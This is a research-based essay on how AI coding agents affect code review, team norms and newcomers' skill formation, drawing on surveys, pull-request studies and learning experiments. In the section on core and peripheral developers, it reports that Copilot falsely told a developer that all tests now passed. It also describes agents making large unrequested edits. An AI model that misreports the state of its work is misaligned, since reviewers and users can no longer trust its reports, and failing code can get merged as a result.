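The main argument against all this is that a pull request from an agent usually still has a person behind it, who may now have to justify more than before. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests that they believed were largely AI-written. It asked how willing they would be to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation if the automated tests had passed. Respondents were less willing to accept every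 kind when AI had written it. The gap was largest for changes meant to tidy the code's structure without altering what it does, which about 52% would probably accept from a person but only 20% from AI.

The survey probably exaggerates the difference, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about additional *human* explanation. But other answers also suggest a difference. Before reviewing AI-written code, 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain it, and 32% looked for an explicit statement of ownership. Only 19% said they applied the same criteria whoever had written the code.

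Reviewers rarely wanted to turn newcomers away. When they suspected that a newcomer had sent in AI-written code with little involvement of their own, 56% would ask the newcomer to show that they understood it before the review began. Only 13% would close a pull request because it looked like unedited AI output. The survey also asked which signs would make such a newcomer credible:

| Sign of a credible newcomer | Rated highly or extremely influential |
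|---|---|
| Responds professionally to the first feedback | 82% |
| Gives evidence of testing beyond "it works for me" | 81% |
| Keeps the change to an appropriate size | 78% |
| Responds to failed automated checks | 72% |
| Has an active GitHub profile | 23% |
| Says they intend to keep contributing | 21% |

Beginners can meet these criteria more easily than a test of reputation. Fred needed months of small fixes to earn trust on the Python mailing list, whereas these reviewers say that a stranger can become credible within a single pull request. The top four signs also cover most of what accountability involves, so a newcomer who repeatedly shows them will have practised it.

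However, an agent can now produce some of these signs. Rahman and colleagues argue that it is hard to respond well to feedback without understanding the change, but Jonah did so by forwarding Piotr's comments to his agent. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 practitioners, probably the same people, considered independent reasoning more important than tests or explanations when deciding whether to approve AI-written changes. But reviewers can't easily tell from written text whether the reasoning is the author's own.

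Newcomers can also get less teaching when reviewers suspect that AI wrote their code. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) lists informal mentoring among the benefits of review that AI-written code puts at risk. Rahman and colleagues received 128 usable answers about effort. In 57% of them, respondents said that reviewers give more time and explanation to people who have visibly worked on a change, and in 45%, they said that reviewing AI-written code with little sign of human work felt more like an audit. One reviewer had stopped writing long educational comments on code that looked like raw AI output, and now asked newcomers to show that they understood a change before helping them. This is fair to reviewers, but a beginner may need the explanation to understand the change.

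It is unclear how often newcomers meet such demanding reviewers. The surveys record what reviewers say they do, and most of the agents' pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues studied received no reviewer comments. A newcomer whose code gets no comments has nothing to answer. When a reviewer does ask a question, it is harder to pass on to an agent if it is spoken rather than written. If Piotr walked over and asked why the calendar had stopped a day early, Jonah would have to know the reason himself.

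## Which working habits do agents pass on?

Coding agents show newcomers some good working habits. They usually read code before they change it, keep most changes fairly small and describe them accurately. But they also let newcomers skip other habits, such as working out exactly what a task requires, trying the program themselves and asking why the code works as it does. Some juniors say they have set themselves strict rules for checking AI output, but the only evidence for this is their own accounts. Most of the evidence on habits comes from sessions with an agent, so it can't show which ones newcomers keep without one.

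### One session, step by step

In another invented example, Jonah has to let passengers cancel a ferry booking online, and he gives the task to an agent. Writing the request gives him a reason to state his intent, including what would count as finished, but he can also just paste in the ticket. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) had 20 students solve programming tasks with GitHub Copilot, which then mainly offered suggestions and chat, and with an agent called OpenHands. With both tools, the students typically copied the task description into the chat. This was sensible for tasks with clear descriptions, but a real ticket may not specify whether a passenger who cancels an hour before departure gets a refund. If the agent picks an answer, Jonah may not notice that there was a decision to make.

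A coding agent probably won't ask a newcomer to clarify a request. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 real sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them, and found that agents rarely asked for clarification. In about 46% of turns, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Some of these users probably didn't know what they wanted until they saw the wrong result.

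An agent can also set out a plan before it edits anything, which gives Jonah a chance to ask why it chose that approach. He may never see a plan if he hands the task to a cloud agent. As *AgentLogs* (2026) describes, a developer assigns such an agent a task or writes a short request, and the agent then works alone until it opens or updates a pull request.

Next the agent looks for the relevant code. The agents in SWE-chat usually read and searched files before changing any, as a senior would want Jonah to do. Help understanding the code was also their users' most common specific request, at 18% of prompts. But a developer can skip reading the code altogether when the agent writes nearly all of it, and sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code grew from under 20% of the total in February to over half in recent months.

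Agents mostly set a reasonable example of keeping changes small. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that the median pull request by an agent changed 90 lines in three files, compared with 88 lines in four files for people. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, found that merged changes by agents also tended to touch fewer files than people's. That may be because people give agents narrower tasks, and agents can still make changes that are too large. One of Chen and colleagues' students complained to the agent about ten unexpected files with more than 1,000 lines each.

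Agents make testing easy, but developers can get out of the habit of trying the program themselves. The students always ran the code by hand when they used Copilot, but with OpenHands they tended to ask the agent to run it and explain what had changed. With OpenHands they also rarely had to set up the software that the code needed, which had taken one student about eight minutes with Copilot. They solved 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot, but 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, though with so few students that majority could be due to chance. One said that Copilot's "bad code and errors" helped them understand the changes. Agents have improved a lot since that experiment in spring 2025, so newcomers now get fewer errors to learn from.

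The agent then writes a summary, which is a good example of documenting *what* changed. Ogenrwot and Businge used four measures of similarity to compare pull request descriptions with the code, and agents' descriptions scored slightly higher than people's on all four. But these measures track how closely a description matches the code, and the reason for a change often isn't in the code. If the company refuses late refunds because the port charges it a fee, Jonah has to find that out and add it to the summary.

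Finally, Jonah approves the work or sends it back. This is his last easy chance to ask the agent why it did what it did. The agent will answer if he asks, but nothing in the session requires him to, and many agent users approve actions without looking closely. Some people do ask, such as the student who wanted to know whether the agent had deleted most of the functions in a file and, if so, why.

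### Rules for agents and expectations of juniors

Teams can change how a session goes by writing an agent instruction file, which the agent finds in the project and adds to its prompt when the session starts (*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, 2026). In October 2026, Zarzycki checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories and found a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 26% of them (*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, 2026). A project's instructions were typically about 800 words long. Roughly half of the projects with instructions had a rule about verifying work before calling it done, and about as many had one about writing tests. These last two shares are approximate, because language models sorted the rules by topic and often disagreed with the human who checked a sample.

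Senior engineers might give juniors much the same advice they give agents. Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025), in *From Correctness to Collaboration*, compared what engineers at one large technology company expect from each. They first sorted the rules in 91 agent instruction files into 15 kinds of behaviour, such as splitting a large task into small steps, running tests before handing work over and asking for help when unsure. Then they interviewed 15 experienced engineers, most of whom had supervised juniors several times, about what they expected from juniors and from agents.

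| What the engineers valued | How they expected juniors to learn it | What they wanted from an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code that others can read and maintain | Mentoring, and revising their code after review | Tedious work such as writing tests, done at once |
| Following the team's standards | Documentation, review comments and talking to seniors | Code rewritten to match the file around it |
| Solving problems well | Exploring the system and gaining experience | Help in carrying out the user's own strategy |
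| Working with others | Getting over their reluctance to ask for help | Clear reasoning, and questions when information is missing |
| Learning from feedback | Accepting criticism in review | Remembering the user's earlier corrections |

The engineers wanted much the same qualities from agents and juniors, but expected only juniors to develop them. They thought an agent would improve only if its user wrote better instructions. They expected juniors to notice how the team worked, ask about it and act on what colleagues told them, because some of the rules weren't written anywhere. One engineer said a team's norms about code must be learned "over time or through talking to the senior people". Another advised juniors not to assume existing code was correct, and to ask colleagues why they had written it that way.

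The engineers all worked for one company, and they described what juniors should do. But the unwritten rules they described resemble those that Fred learned on the Python mailing list and David did not.

### Are written rules easier to learn?

People usually learn a project's norms through review, as Zarzycki points out, but an agent often starts a task without that history, so projects write the norms down for it in files such as AGENTS.md. Newcomers can read these files too, and a junior who is afraid to ask how the team names its tests may find the answer there. Open-source projects already had CONTRIBUTING files for people. *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short* (2026) describes them as covering topics such as choosing a task, setting up the software and submitting a change. Agent instruction files often add detailed conventions that a newcomer would otherwise learn by breaking them.

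But they seldom explain these conventions. Zarzycki found that 74% of instructions came without a reason, and only 11% of projects with instructions cited an incident or other evidence for any of them. Marit told Jonah why he should write a failing test first. The same instruction in a file, without the reason, would get an agent to write the test, but it wouldn't help Jonah decide when such a test is pointless.

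He may also never break the rule, because the agent follows it for him. Reviewers then have no reason to correct him, and he misses a conversation in which he might have learned why the rule exists. *Agent READMEs* (2025) notes that these files spare developers from explaining the same rules in every session. This is a clear advantage with an agent, which may need the explanation each time, but a junior might need it only once or twice and could ask questions.

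The files also leave out much of what newcomers need to know about dealing with people. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) examined 50 repositories and found that their instruction files mainly covered commands, coding conventions and where to put tests. The projects wrote much less about who is accountable for a change or what reviewers need. In Zarzycki's census, only 8% of the projects with instructions addressed human contributors anywhere in them.

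Some rules would be bad advice for a person. One file in Dong and colleagues' study forbade the agent to start a message with "Great" or "Sure" and told it not to be conversational. A junior who wrote to colleagues like that could seem rude. Not every rule records something the team decided, either. A third of the instruction sets in the census showed signs that a tool had generated or inserted text, that the project shared text with other projects, or that an agent had helped create the file. Most projects edited their instructions later, so they had at least looked at them again.

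No one seems to have tested whether newcomers learn norms better from these files. The files probably make conventions easier to look up but leave the judgment behind them as hard to learn as before, or harder if senior developers assume the files have explained everything.

### Who reviews the changes

Reviewers could still supply the missing reasons, but agents now do much of the reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,616 pull requests by agents with 5,574 by people in the same GitHub repositories.

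| | Agent-authored | Human-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any recorded review | 71.08% | 65.48% |
| Reviewed ones examined only by agents | 57.63% | 52.93% |
| Reviewed ones examined only by people | 8.08% | 25.21% |
| Reviewed ones examined by both | 34.29% | 21.86% |
| Human comments that were commands to an agent | 25.92% | 1.63% |

People still reviewed agents' work, commenting on about 30% of pull requests whether an agent or a person had written them. Duma and colleagues could not count people who read a change and approved it without commenting, and they did not account for the changes' size or difficulty.

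But reviewers did write different things on agents' pull requests, where about a quarter of their comments were commands, such as telling a named agent to fix the formatting. Someone writing to an agent doesn't need to persuade it or spare its feelings, and can leave out the reason for a request if the agent will comply anyway. A newcomer who reads such a discussion learns how to direct an agent, which is useful, but sees less of how one developer explains a problem to another. The remaining comments weren't all instructive either, since they included a bare "looks good to me".

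Newcomers can't avoid this by writing their code by hand. More than half of the reviewed pull requests written by people also got comments only from agents. If an agent is the only reviewer, a newcomer may get a correct fix without finding out whether anyone on the project cares about the fault.

### Regular contributors and occasional ones

Developers with different standing in a project also use agents differently. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* compared core developers with less active, peripheral developers across 9,427 agent pull requests up to August 2025. Core developers were roughly the top fifth by their share of a project's pull requests and reviews.

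The typical developer, core or peripheral, had used an agent for two pull requests, but a few peripheral developers had used one far more often. Peripheral developers divided their accepted agent work almost evenly among bug fixes, new features, documentation and tests. Core developers used agents more for documentation and tests, which made up 43% of their accepted agent work. They also wrote more review comments on agents' work and more often suggested a different approach. Both groups accepted about three quarters of the agents' changes without editing them.

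Peripheral and core developers differed more in how they finished the work. Of the agent changes they had requested, peripheral developers merged 19.1% without running any automated checks, compared with 11.2% for core developers. In one case, a peripheral developer told Copilot that the checks were failing. Copilot replied that all tests now passed, but they didn't. After several more attempts, the developer merged the change with two checks still failing. In another case, a core developer corrected the formatting, tidied Copilot's tests, and merged the change only after every check had passed.

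The study doesn't show that newcomers learn careless habits from agents. Everyone in it had contributed code before coding agents became available, and a peripheral developer on one project may be a senior engineer elsewhere. The researchers also did not compare how the same people treated agent-written and handwritten changes. Peripheral developers may always have been less strict about checks, perhaps because they wouldn't have to maintain the code. If so, agents would mainly increase the number of changes that are checked less strictly.

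### Juniors who make their own rules

Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil who had between four months and about two years of experience. The interviewees said that being able to check the result mattered most when they decided whether to use AI for a task, more than deadlines or difficulty. One used AI only for things she already knew how to do, because otherwise she couldn't tell whether the answer was right.

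The juniors described four ways of protecting themselves:

- They review all output before they accept it.
- They refuse to use anything they don't understand.
- They ask the AI to explain itself, and argue with its suggestions.
- They keep practising without it, for example by doing some tasks by hand.

These routines didn't depend on how long someone had worked. An intern with about eight months' experience questioned whether the AI's suggestions were redundant or would slow the program down. Another, with only four months' experience, insisted on understanding why something works. But he said he didn't use AI at work, so his case is weak evidence that newcomers learn to use it carefully.

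The juniors sometimes broke their own rule. One let AI write a business rule for a financial project without knowing what the rule was. The client noticed an error in it, and the team had to reverse operations. The intern who questioned the AI's suggestions had also used AI to add Google Maps to a program without understanding the topic. He asked a colleague to review the result but still felt uneasy.

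Their answers about dependence are another reason for caution. Nearly all of them said that AI makes developers dependent, but nearly all denied that they had become dependent themselves. Bastos and Ribeiro, who did not watch anyone work, acknowledge that people may describe their habits as more sensible than they are.

The origin of these routines is also unclear. One junior had learned from a team leader who disliked AI and taught him by hand. Another worked for a company that trained its staff to use AI, and said that the more you study the tool, "the less faith you have in it". Some of their caution may have come from people. The interviews show that inexperienced developers can know what careful use requires, but they don't show that agents taught them this.

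### Passing tests without understanding

Even developers with good checking routines can end up with code they can't explain. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) developed a method called "Say, Do, Understand", which separately records what developers write to an agent, what they do on screen and what they can explain afterwards. They tried it with ten experienced developers, who averaged 6.5 years of professional work. In March 2026, each developer spent up to two and a quarter hours adding features to a golf application of about 67,000 lines that they had never seen. They used GitHub Copilot, which by then was also an agent.

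The researchers ran 136 tests on the finished code. They also asked the developers to explain how they had worked and how their solution functioned. Three language models graded the answers on the first two tasks against the code each developer had written. Eight of the ten developers were in the upper half on both measures or the lower half on both. But one developer, whose code passed 112 tests, scored 0 out of 14 for understanding and said, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Another scored 10 for understanding, though their code passed only 31 tests.

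The developer who scored 0 had asked the agent to check its work in about 30% of prompts and had rarely reviewed the output personally. The five developers with the lowest scores for understanding asked for such checks in 22% of their prompts, and the other five in 15%. With ten people, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers don't claim that asking for checks reduces understanding. It's also possible that people ask for more checks because they are lost.

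The four most successful developers, who did well on both measures, spent less than 2% of their time looking at source code and about a quarter of it watching the agent work. They also inspected the running application more than the others did. They were experienced and could probably tell from the agent's actions what it was doing. A newcomer who watched for just as long might not understand what they saw.

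A team that looks only at test results would have rated the developer who understood nothing above most of the others. Jonah's team could misjudge him in the same way. He could ask the agent to verify that cancellation works, or book a ferry on the test site, cancel it and check the refund himself. His finished pull request might look the same either way.

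## Do novices who use AI assistants still build skill?

Developers can't honestly vouch for code they can't judge. Jonah may believe he should answer for his pull requests, but if he can't tell whether the refund code is right, his approval gives Piotr no reason to trust the code. So if agents help newcomers finish their work but keep them from learning to program, they also make it harder for newcomers to be accountable for that work.

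In most of the programming experiments described here, people who used AI did at least as well on the task as those who didn't, but then understood or remembered less of what they had produced. Researchers tested this within minutes or days, and most of the experiments used chatbots rather than agents. Outside programming, some experiments found that AI harmed learning and one found that it helped. Many of the results fit the popular view that people learn when they ask AI for explanations but not when they ask for solutions. However, participants nearly always chose how to use the AI, so careful learners may simply have asked better questions.

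### Performance with the tool and ability without it

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does while practising, from learning, which is what they can still do later and in new conditions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. Practice that feels hard often produces more durable learning, because people have to recall things and correct their own mistakes. An AI assistant that takes over these parts of a task can therefore raise performance while reducing learning. So researchers have to test skills, like norms, without the assistant.

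They usually report the results in standard deviations. The standard deviation of a set of test scores measures how widely they spread around the average. Dividing the difference between two groups' averages by it gives an effect size called Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

If two groups' averages are 6 points apart on a test with a standard deviation of 12 points, the effect size, *d*, is 0.5. When scores follow a bell curve, this means that an average member of the better group scores higher than about 69% of the other group. That share is 58% when *d* is 0.2 and 79% when it is 0.8. Effect sizes allow results from different tests to be compared, but a large effect can still come from a trivial test or disappear within a week.

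### Developers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 developers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write both a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran and code that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Half of them, chosen at random, had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could and, after the tasks, gave them a quiz without AI.

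In the first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (*d* = 0.738). The paper describes this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15%. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this could be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes of the session writing to the assistant.

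The gap was largest on questions about finding faults. The developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them what goes wrong in Trio. The quiz tested whether developers could read code, find faults in it and understand the library's ideas, not whether they could write code. Jonah needs those skills to check an agent's work, even if he always has an assistant to write the code.

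These developers were new to Trio, but many were experienced programmers. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, yet 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, but four people are too few to show how large the effect is for beginners.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant:

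| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
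| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, close to the score of the group without AI. They seem to have learned as much as they would have on their own, but not more. The 86% score comes from only two people. The people who kept asking for fixes were the slowest and scored the lowest. This may be because the assistant did the debugging and they learned little from it, or because they were confused from the start and so asked for more fixes.

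### Students who forget their own code

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with real beginners at the University of New South Wales. First-year students had half an hour to do three short tasks in C, a programming language used in their introductory course. Of the 55 students whose results the researchers analysed, 29 had ChatGPT-4.5 and 26 had Google with its AI features turned off. Afterwards, the students answered ten questions about the tasks without seeing their code, and two days later they answered the same questions again. Three markers graded the answers without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

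| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards | 48% | 85% |
| Share of the submitted code they considered their own | 45% | 81% |

The difference in recall was about 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations both times. The ChatGPT group did not forget faster over the two days, so they had probably learned less to begin with. They also spent an average of 16 minutes on the tasks, compared with 24 for the others, which may explain much of the difference. Outside a laboratory, though, people often use AI because it saves time, and few would spend the eight minutes saved studying the code.

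Bergh and Vassar asked about general concepts and about details of the submitted programs. A student who forgets those details can still be able to write a similar program the next week, but the researchers did not test for this. According to *Knowledge Markers* (2026), a 2023 experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues did test later performance. Novices given an AI code generator for introductory Python tasks completed more tasks and scored higher, and they did no worse on later tasks without it. So AI can help beginners produce code without measurably reducing their ability, at least in some courses and over short periods.

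The students' sense of ownership is more directly relevant to accountability. Those who had used ChatGPT considered less than half of the code they submitted to be their own. They may still have been willing to answer for it, like the participants in Seo and colleagues' study, but a student who can't remember a single line of a program would struggle to explain it to a reviewer.

### When an agent writes the code

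The tools discussed so far were all chatbots or code generators, but Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web game, a version of noughts and crosses on a larger board. Half the students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files directly and let them accept or reject its changes. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave at most five lines of general example code, so they had to write the program or adapt the examples themselves. Both systems ran on GPT-4.1.

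The students then answered questions about their own programs, such as which functions the code contained and what a particular piece of it was for. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add new features, such as a reset button, and this time everyone had only the restricted chatbot.

Students with the agent built the game faster and more accurately, but understood their code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They were about as good as the other students at predicting how changing a line would affect the game. On average, they were no better or worse at adding the new features. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the agent had given them a better program to start from, but that they found it harder to extend because they knew it less well, and that these two effects cancelled out.

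The study also shows that an agent can hide differences between newcomers. Before the experiment, the students took a short web programming test. Students with higher scores built better games if they used the chatbot. Among those who used the agent, scores didn't predict the quality of the game, but they still predicted how well the students understood the code.

The students could mostly judge their own understanding, since their ratings were related to how well they did on the questions. Many preferred the agent anyway because it was quick and easy, and one student asked what the point of learning was if AI could build everything. A junior developer in the same position could tell a reviewer, "I don't fully understand this part." Whether they do depends more on the team's norms than on their skill.

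This experiment is limited evidence about skill. Someone who understands one program may still be unable to write the next one, and the students had over five years of coding experience on average. The comparison group also used an unusually restrictive chatbot, so the results don't show how an agent compares with an ordinary chatbot. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because people using agents can spend less time thinking about what to ask. That is plausible, but neither team tested it.

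### Fractions, reading and essays

Larger experiments have tested subjects other than programming. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 adults recruited online. About half the participants, chosen at random, practised with a GPT-5 chatbot in a sidebar. In the fraction trials, the researchers had given the chatbot each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. Everyone could skip a problem without penalty.

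| Task and number of people analysed | Solved without AI: AI group | Solved without AI: control group | *d* | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial (305) | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial (585) | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The minus signs mean that people who had used AI did worse. Fan gives −0.42 as the trials' overall result, but it comes only from the reading test. The second fractions trial was larger and more reliable than the first. In the first, the researchers excluded people who solved too few practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. In the second, the researchers screened everyone beforehand, and the effect fell by more than half and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically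 significant.

Participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers, so some may have stopped trying because they were annoyed at losing the AI assistant, even if they were no less able. Liu and colleagues count this loss of persistence as a harm in itself. But they tested people only immediately afterwards, so they couldn't distinguish brief annoyance from a lasting change.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found instead that students learned more when they could use AI. The study gave 211 undergraduates at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use AI, with a ChatGPT account already open. On a test straight afterwards, without AI, this group scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others.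 A week later, they still scored 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher and also wrote better essays, again without AI.

One likely reason is that Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same amount of time, so students with AI spent less time writing and more reading and looking things up. A junior whose agent finishes a task early may have to start the next task instead of using the time to read. The type of knowledge probably matters too. An explanation can teach someone how gene editing works, but people get better at fractions mainly by doing them, and the chatbot in Liu and colleagues' trials could do all the fraction problems. Programming involves both kinds of learning. Jonah could learn what a database is from a good explanation, but finding faults in unfamiliar code probably takes practice.

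Even the gain after a week may not predict longer-term results. Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui with 120 students. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

### Do explanations protect learning?

The conflicting results would make more sense if learning depended on what people asked AI to do. Researchers saw such differences before coding agents were common. In *The Widening Gap* (2024), Prather and colleagues watched 21 novices program with generative AI. Nearly all solved the problem, but some of the stronger students used AI to speed up work they already understood, while struggling students often overestimated how much they understood. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) cites a later review in which about two-thirds of 58 studies of AI agents in programming education reported over-reliance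 that led to superficial learning, though that count doesn't measure how much learning students lost.

The later experiments offer some support for the idea, beyond the six groups in Shen and Tamkin's study. Contractor and Reyes used chat logs to sort the students who had used AI. About 61% had mainly worked with it, for example by asking for explanations, 9% had mainly had it write for them, and 27% had done both. The 9%, probably fewer than ten students, handed in better essays on the first day but had lost this advantage a week later. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, people who said they had mostly asked for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems alone. Those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%.

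All these people chose how to use the AI, so differences in their results may partly reflect differences between the people themselves. In Liu and colleagues' study, the 37 people in the AI group who said they had not used the chatbot solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group, who had also practised without AI. The chatbot can hardly explain this difference, so the people who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated on average. The groups had looked similar on an earlier test, but that test had only three easy problems. People who ask for hints may also be better learners to begin with.

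Balepur and colleagues' results fit the idea less well. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on understanding, slightly below the 65% average for students who had pasted in parts of the instructions. The nine students who had worked out what they wanted in programming terms before asking the agent to write it had the highest average, 74%. These groups overlapped, because 25 of the 27 agent users had pasted in instructions at some point. People may also ask for explanations because they are already confused. Still, reading an explanation may teach a learner less than having to come up with an idea first.

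Researchers could settle the matter by randomly telling some people to ask for explanations and others to ask for solutions. None of the trials that Fan reviewed did so. Three of them randomised what the AI offered instead:

- Bastani and colleagues studied about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot later scored 17% lower on an exam than students without AI, but a version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable loss.
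- Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback over a semester. Students whose feedback only prompted them to reflect were less likely to revise their work than those whose feedback gave directions.
- Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise responding with empathy while an AI model assessed and guided them. Most of the skills they measured improved by about one standard deviation.

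The first trial is good evidence that easy access to solutions can reduce learning. It doesn't show that a junior who could get a solution at any moment would learn as much by asking for an explanation. The second trial gives a reason not to make novices do all the thinking, since some didn't know how to respond to a question. In the third, people did the practice themselves and the AI only commented on it, which is more like a colleague's code review than like working with an agent.

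*AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 54 programming learners to an ordinary chatbot, an AI teacher or an AI system with a workbench where they could write, run and debug code. Among those who started out knowing less, scores rose by 28.4 percentage points with the workbench and by 26.0 and 21.8 points with the other two. All three groups learned a good deal, but each had at most 19 people in total and none worked without AI, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the AI.

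Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, randomised how many points people lost for requesting help. They gave 124 adults puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. During the middle part of the session, some could press a button to reveal where one object belonged. The help came from a simulated helper rather than an AI model, and it was always right but never included an explanation. Some people lost 0.1 points per request and others lost 0.18, while a third group had no help.

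People asked for help about twice as often when it was cheap as when it was expensive. From the first part of the session to the last, when nobody had help, the group with cheap help sped up by 1.32 correctly placed objects per minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66 and the group without help by 1.95. The evidence for these differences is weak. The researchers used a more lenient test than usual, and the groups were equally accurate at the end.

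The clearer pattern was that people who spent more of their time on a puzzle working alone before asking for help improved more. Once the researchers accounted for this and for initial ability, the number of requests made no further difference. Participants chose when to ask, so those who waited may have been better or more determined solvers. Still, the pattern suggests a version of the idea that fits programming at least as well. How much Jonah learns may depend on whether he tries to find the fault before he asks, not on whether he then asks for an explanation or a fix.

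Advising juniors to try first and to ask why is sensible, but it will remain unproven until someone randomly assigns these habits in an experiment. The habits may not take much extra time. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who asked for explanations took 22 to 24 minutes on average, compared with 19.5 for those who had the assistant write everything.

### Seven years of practice records

Experiments that last an hour can't show the effects of practising with AI for years. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied records from 2018 to 2025 for 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people solve programming problems and compete in contests. The site doesn't record whether someone used AI, so he looked for traces that AI might leave: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem, and fewer quick retries to fix errors. He combined these into a score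 and compared it with users' contest ratings, which work like chess ratings.

For most users, a score one standard deviation higher after ChatGPT's release was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of their average gain. Yao found no significant link among users who had qualified for one of two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Among users who started in the AI era and reached the university contest, those who shifted more towards AI-style practice tended to have somewhat higher team scores there, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

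Yao suggests that AI slows people down when it replaces their practice and can help when it supports that practice, and that the people who get through the supervised contests mostly use it as support. In chess, by comparison, training with computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A chess computer acts as the opponent, so players still have to find their own moves, whereas a coding assistant can do the learner's work.

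However, the traces may have other causes. A strong programmer also solves problems at the first attempt, so the score may reflect AI use in one group and talent in the other. Practice had been shifting in this direction, but the timing didn't match the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. Ratings come from unsupervised online contests, where some people may also use AI. Even the ordinary users practise competitive programming in their spare time, and Jonah would probably use an agent for different reasons.

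School records show a similar gap between work with AI and tests without it. The Decoder reports on a study of more than 26,000 Chinese students in which AI use was associated with 18% higher homework marks but 20% lower scores on closed-book exams after six months. Fan also describes data from an online learning platform. After ChatGPT appeared, students there spent less time on problems that AI could solve, and their scores fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones. Neither study focused on programming, and students who rely on AI for homework may differ from their classmates in other ways.

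### What is known about people at work

Very few researchers have tested how well people learning an occupation perform without AI. The customer-support workers described earlier stayed faster when their assistant was down, so people can sometimes learn lasting skills from AI. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers used an AI drafting assistant and then did a task without it. Senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had the assistant. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly, possibly because some learned from the assistant while others relied on it instead of learning. If the same happens to junior developers, an average effect near zero could hide juniors who are falling behind.

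*New Technologies and Productivity* (2025), an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a plan to study 800 final-year apprentices in IT specialisms and digital administration at vocational schools in Germany. These apprentices are closer to the novices this question is about. A random half will use ChatGPT, and the rest will work without internet access. They will do four tasks, some harder than their training requires, and after each one answer questions that test whether they understood it.

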